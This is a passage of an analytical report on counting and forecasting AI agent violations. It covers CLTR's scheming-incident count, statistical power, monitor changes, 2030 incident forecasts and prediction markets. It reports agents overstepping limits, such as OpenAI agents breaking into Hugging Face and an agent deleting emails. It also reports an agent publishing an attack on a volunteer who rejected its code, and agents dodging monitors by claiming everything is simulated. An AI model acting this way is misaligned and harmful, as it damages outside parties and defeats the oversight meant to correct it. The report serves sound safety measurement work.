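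The UK's Health and Safety Executive has an alternative to the tiers that addresses part of this problem. As AIChE describes it, the method pairs two measures for each barrier. For devices that stop tanks from overfilling, the measures are the share of devices that pass inspection and the number of overfills and near misses caused by device failures. If nearly all the devices pass but the tanks keep overfilling, the inspection is testing the wrong thing. AIChE's main reservation is that measures tailored to one site are hard to compare with another's. Such measures therefore suit a developer's own use better than a public ranking.

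For OpenAI's alerts, the second measure could be the number of times staff let a run continue and later wished they had stopped it. OpenAI has since changed the rule, and for the most severe alerts staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company could test this the way plants test their emergency plans, by sending a realistic test alert without warning the people on call and recording whether they stop the run.

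## Whether a trend can be measured and forecast

OpenAI's agents committed smaller violations for two months before they broke into Hugging Face, so developers have good reason to track whether violations are becoming more common. Regulators want the same information about the whole industry. Several published counts show the number of violations rising, but none adjusts for how much people used agents.

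### A fivefold rise in five months

The most detailed evidence of a rise comes from *Scheming in the wild*, by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank. Its researchers looked for posts on X in which people had shared screenshots of AI systems misbehaving, or links to the conversations. They found 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. The first month had 65 and the last had 319, almost five times as many.

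The search began with 3.4 million posts that mentioned an AI system, used a word suggesting misconduct or alarm, and included an image or a chat link. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9 on how strongly they showed an AI system defying its user's intentions or concealing something. Of these, 895 scored 5 or more, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents.

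The scoring was fairly reliable. Two people who scored 52 of the posts reached a weighted kappa of 0.70, compared with 0.31 for severity in MIT's study. Opus 4.6 agreed with their combined scores slightly better than they had agreed with each other. But most of the 698 incidents were weak cases, with 516 scoring the minimum of 5 and only 30 scoring 7 or more. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that offered code to matplotlib, a popular software library, and published a blog post attacking the volunteer who rejected it.

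CLTR checked whether the count rose simply because people were talking more about AI. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold, both much less than incidents did. In a regression, incidents grew by about 47% a month. Adding both measures of discussion lowered the growth coefficient from 0.013 to 0.008 a day, or about 27% a month. More discussion therefore explains part of the rise but leaves much of it unexplained.

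The adjustment can't show that agents behaved worse, because the amount of discussion doesn't measure how much people used agents. Ten new models and agent frameworks came out during those five months, including OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. Someone who switches from a chatbot to a coding agent may post about AI as often as before, but now has a tool that can delete files. CLTR acknowledges that wider use or changes in reporting could explain the rise, and that its method can't reliably track whether models are becoming more inclined to misbehave.

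Publicity may also have increased the number of reports. The researchers merged 112 posts about Yue's emails into one incident, but the story's popularity could have encouraged other people to share their own experiences.

CLTR has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, gives 158 incidents for June and 306 for July. Headlines such as The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) called this a record. The 338 incidents in the 30 days to 7 August come to 11.3 a day, only slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. At 47% growth a month, there would have been about 2,000 incidents in those 30 days.

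The count had therefore almost doubled in a month but was about the same as in March. The Hugging Face break-in made the news in July, which may have prompted more people to post.

### Four reasons a count can rise

A developer's count of violations can rise because people run more agents, because each run lasts longer, because monitors catch more, or because agents behave worse at each opportunity. If each step of a run is one opportunity, the number of violations found is

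runs × steps per run × violations per step × share of violations found

In this invented example, all four change at once:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000 | 60,000 | 6 times as many |
| Steps per run | 20 | 40 | Twice as many |
| Violations per 1,000 steps | 1 | 0.17 | One sixth |
| Share of violations found | 50% | 75% | 1.5 times as high |
| Violations found | 100 | 300 | 3 times as many |
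| Violations found per 100 runs | 1 | 0.5 | Half |

The published total of violations triples while the rate per run halves. The halved rate understates the improvement because the runs are longer and the monitors are better. The agents are one-sixth as likely to commit a violation at each step of a run.

If the number of runs, their length and the monitoring had stayed the same, the same rise from 100 to 300 would have meant that agents were violating boundaries three times as often. A reader who sees only the total can't tell which case occurred.

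The total still matters to people outside the company. In the example, the real number of violations doubles from 200 to 400, so other firms suffer more of them even though the agents have improved. A hospital deciding how much to spend on security should care about the total, while a regulator judging whether a developer's training works should care about the rate per step.

The share of violations found can change quickly. In *AI*, a newsletter article from September, Parekh (2026) described incidents at the leading developers as going "from a Trickle to a Flood". The increase came largely from OpenAI and Anthropic searching old records, so much of the misconduct was months old. Detection can also get worse. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A falling count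 could therefore mean that agents have become harder to catch.

### How many events a trend needs

Even with perfect monitoring and the same number of runs each year, small counts go up and down by chance. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its violation rate has halved between two periods with equal numbers of runs. Each violation has a one-half chance of falling in the first period if the rate hasn't changed, and a two-thirds chance if it has halved. The developer needs enough violations to tell these two probabilities apart.

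The usual standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real halving, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of violations needed is then about

*n* = [(1.96 × √(½ × ½) + 0.84 × √(⅔ × ⅓)) / (⅔ − ½)]² ≈ 68

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm limit and the 0.84 from the power. Rounding the total up to a multiple of three gives 69 violations, with 46 in the first period and 23 in the second.

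How long it takes to reach 46 depends on the kind of event:

| Kind of event | Rate in 2026 | Needed for about 46 events |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at an outside company, all developers | About 10 a year | 4.6 years |
| Run with a break-in, Anthropic's first search | 6 in 141,006 runs | 1.1 million runs |
| Run with a violation by Mythos 5 in AISI's test | 9 in 43 runs | 220 runs |
| Run that exceeded its authority, AuthorizationBench | 19.2% of runs | 240 runs |

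The second period has to be as long as the first, so it would take about nine years to confirm that break-ins had halved. A benchmark could detect the same change in an afternoon with about 240 runs on each of two models. A trend in the most severe tier will therefore take years to detect, but trends in the lower tiers will show sooner. However, the previous section's evidence suggests that a fall in minor violations is weak evidence about the risk of severe ones unless the two share a cause.

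A single developer has even less data. Anthropic has disclosed four break-ins. If it had none in the next period with the same exposure, that would look like a complete success. But even if the underlying rate had not changed, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that four independent break-ins across the two periods all fell in the first.

The figures of 46 and 23 violations are also minimums, because they assume that violations occur independently. CLTR's daily counts varied 1.8 times as much as independent events would, which raises the requirement to about 83 and 41. Agents that copy each other could raise it much further. Smaller improvements also take more data to detect. Detecting a 20% fall takes about 350 violations in the first period and 280 in the second.

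### What breaks a series

Few things in AI stay the same for even nine months, and a data series breaks when what is counted, or how it is counted, changes so much that the numbers before and after no longer measure the same thing.

A new model is the most obvious cause of a break in a trend. In Anthropic's Siren test, several later models misused bait outside the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5, so an annual average across all these models would depend mostly on how soon customers upgraded.

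Changes to permissions can have a similar effect. The count falls when a company allows something it used to forbid, and rises when it bans something agents already do.

The tools for finding and grading violations also change. MIT's incident tracker has relied on Claude Sonnet 4, but MIT plans to use a better-performing model with clearer instructions. If MIT applied the new model and instructions only to new entries, incidents might seem to become more or less severe in the month of the switch.

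MIT will avoid this by reclassifying the entire AI Incident Database, which is the cleanest solution when the old records still exist. Reclassifying everything is practical for a public collection with fewer than 2,000 entries. A developer with hundreds of millions of transcripts could probably reclassify only a random sample, and would have to store old transcripts that its customers may want deleted.

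Another solution is to run the old and new monitors on the same transcripts for a while. If the old monitor finds 40 violations in a month and the new one finds 60, the developer can multiply its earlier totals by 1.5 to put them on the new scale.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many violations both monitors missed. The old monitor found 30 of the new one's 60, which suggests that it catches half of all violations. The new monitor found 30 of the old one's 40, or three quarters. Together these figures imply about 80 violations in total, ten more than the 70 that at least one monitor found. The real total is probably higher, because two AI monitors may miss the same violations, such as those an agent excuses by claiming that everything around it is simulated.

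Running both monitors roughly doubles computing and review costs during the overlap. The correction may also go out of date, because a factor of 1.5 measured on one model's violations could be wrong for a successor that hides its actions differently.

To find out whether its agents have changed, a developer can run every new model on a fixed set of tasks, with the same tools, instructions and step limit. This removes the effects of customer growth and changing permissions. But the tasks will resemble real work less over time, and they may leak into training data. The developer could keep some tasks secret and replace a fifth of them each year, running the old and new versions of the test on the same model to link the scores. It would then have to pay people to write realistic tasks every year. A fixed test also doesn't measure how many violations happen in the world.

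Changes in permissions are easier to correct for. For a year after changing a rule, a company could count violations under both the old rule and the new one, as long as its logs record both what the agent did and whether the action was allowed at the time.

### The forecast for 2030

The best-known type of forecast extends a past count into the future. *AI Incident Forecasting*, which won a forecasting hackathon, predicted that yearly entries in the AI Incident Database would grow 6- to 11-fold within five years. Its median forecast for 2030 was 1,902 incidents, with a 90% chance that the number would fall between about 1,250 and 2,500.

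The forecasters fitted a Poisson regression, a standard method for predicting counts, to the database's annual totals. They allowed the growth rate to change in 2021, gave recent years more weight, scaled up the incomplete figures for 2025, and used simulations to produce the range. The model predicted the totals from the date alone. Its median forecast grows by roughly 45% a year from 2025 to 2030, close to the 44% rise from 149 to 215 between 2023 and 2024. A further step smoothed out any dips, so the model could not forecast a decline.

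The "6 to 11 times" increase is relative to the 215 incidents recorded for 2024. Relative to the model's median of 302 for 2025, the increase is about 4 to 8 times.

If anything, the forecast has been too low so far. When the forecasters tested the model on 2022, 2023 and 2024 using only earlier data, it underestimated each year's total by 5% to 19%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025, while the median forecast was 302.

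The forecast of 438 for 2026 also looks reasonable. Atherton (2025), an editor at the AI Incident Database, reported that entry numbers had reached 1253 by the end of October 2025. The database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page has since shown an entry numbered 1697, an increase of 444 in roughly a year. This is only a rough check, because editors sometimes add events long after they happened.

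The late additions also change the counts for earlier years. The forecasters' data had 215 incidents for 2024, but Stanford HAI's newer figure is 233. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that totals for earlier years keep changing. There has been less time to add late entries for recent years, so comparing them with older years understates growth.

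The range for 2030 deserves less trust than the median's track record suggests. The forecasters adjusted the range's width until all three test years fell inside it, then reported that it was well calibrated. A range that was right only 60% of the time would still contain all three years about one time in five.

The forecast's larger weakness is that it predicts entries compiled from press reports, and TIME notes that the rise in these entries partly reflects growing media attention. The count also depends heavily on the database. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD's separate monitor counted 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The OECD's monitor also differs in what it counts as a single event. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety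 Concerns* (2026) groups CLTR's 300-odd incidents for July into one entry.

Little of this growth concerns agents. About half of the reported incidents in the AI Incident Database now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, according to MIT, and fraud and manipulation have taken up a growing share. Entry 1697, for example, is about a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. The forecast category closest to agent violations, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", had 34 incidents in 2023 and 40 in 2024. That difference could easily be chance, so the forecast of 206 for 2030 is based on very little data. The overall forecast could help a newsroom or an incident database plan its staffing, but it is almost no help in predicting whether agents will stay within their limits.

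### What prediction markets count as an incident

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have to define an incident precisely enough to settle bets. The definitions on Manifold, a play-money site, differ so much that the odds can't be compared.

Manifold's market *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* stood at 21% before the summer's break-ins. For the market to resolve yes, the company must be worth more than $10 billion, and its own staff must have started the agent without meaning to cause damage. The attack on Hugging Face wouldn't count, because OpenAI's staff started those agents. OpenAI is worth more than $10 billion, so the damage its agents did to its own research infrastructure might count if it was serious enough.

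Another Manifold question resolves yes only if an AI system loses control and directly causes more than $100 million in damage in 2026. At $500,000 a day, OpenAI's log search would have to run for 200 days to reach that amount, and traders could still dispute whether the cost of an investigation counts as direct damage.

Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million toward its $1 billion threshold. In 2025, traders gave such an event a 25% chance by the end of 2026 and 71% by the end of 2030. Manifold's *The first real AI safety incident will occur* has no threshold and depends on whether a *Forbes* columnist decides that his own prediction came true.

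These questions are mostly about disasters. The first three could resolve "no" in a year with ten break-ins, or "yes" because of a single expensive accident in a year when agents had otherwise behaved better than ever. The odds may help an insurer, but they are not forecasts of the number or rate of violations.

A more useful forecast would predict exposure (how often agents are run) and the violation rate separately. Suppose a developer expects its customers to run agents 3 to 10 times as often next year, and expects better models to cut violations per run to between a fifth and a half of the present rate. Multiplying the two low estimates, and then the two high ones, gives a total between 0.6 and 5 times this year's. The range is wide enough to include both a fall and a large rise because little is known about either number and the two are moving in opposite directions.

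Such a forecast requires developers to publish how many runs their customers make, which competitors would like to know. Developers must also agree on whether a ten-minute run counts the same as a 34-hour run. An independent assessor could publish the growth in exposure as a multiple without revealing the underlying number. If total incidents then quadrupled, outsiders could check whether the developer had misjudged how much its customers would use the models or how often the models would violate boundaries. A forecast that gives only a total, such as 1,902 incidents in 2030, doesn't allow that check, even if it is correct.
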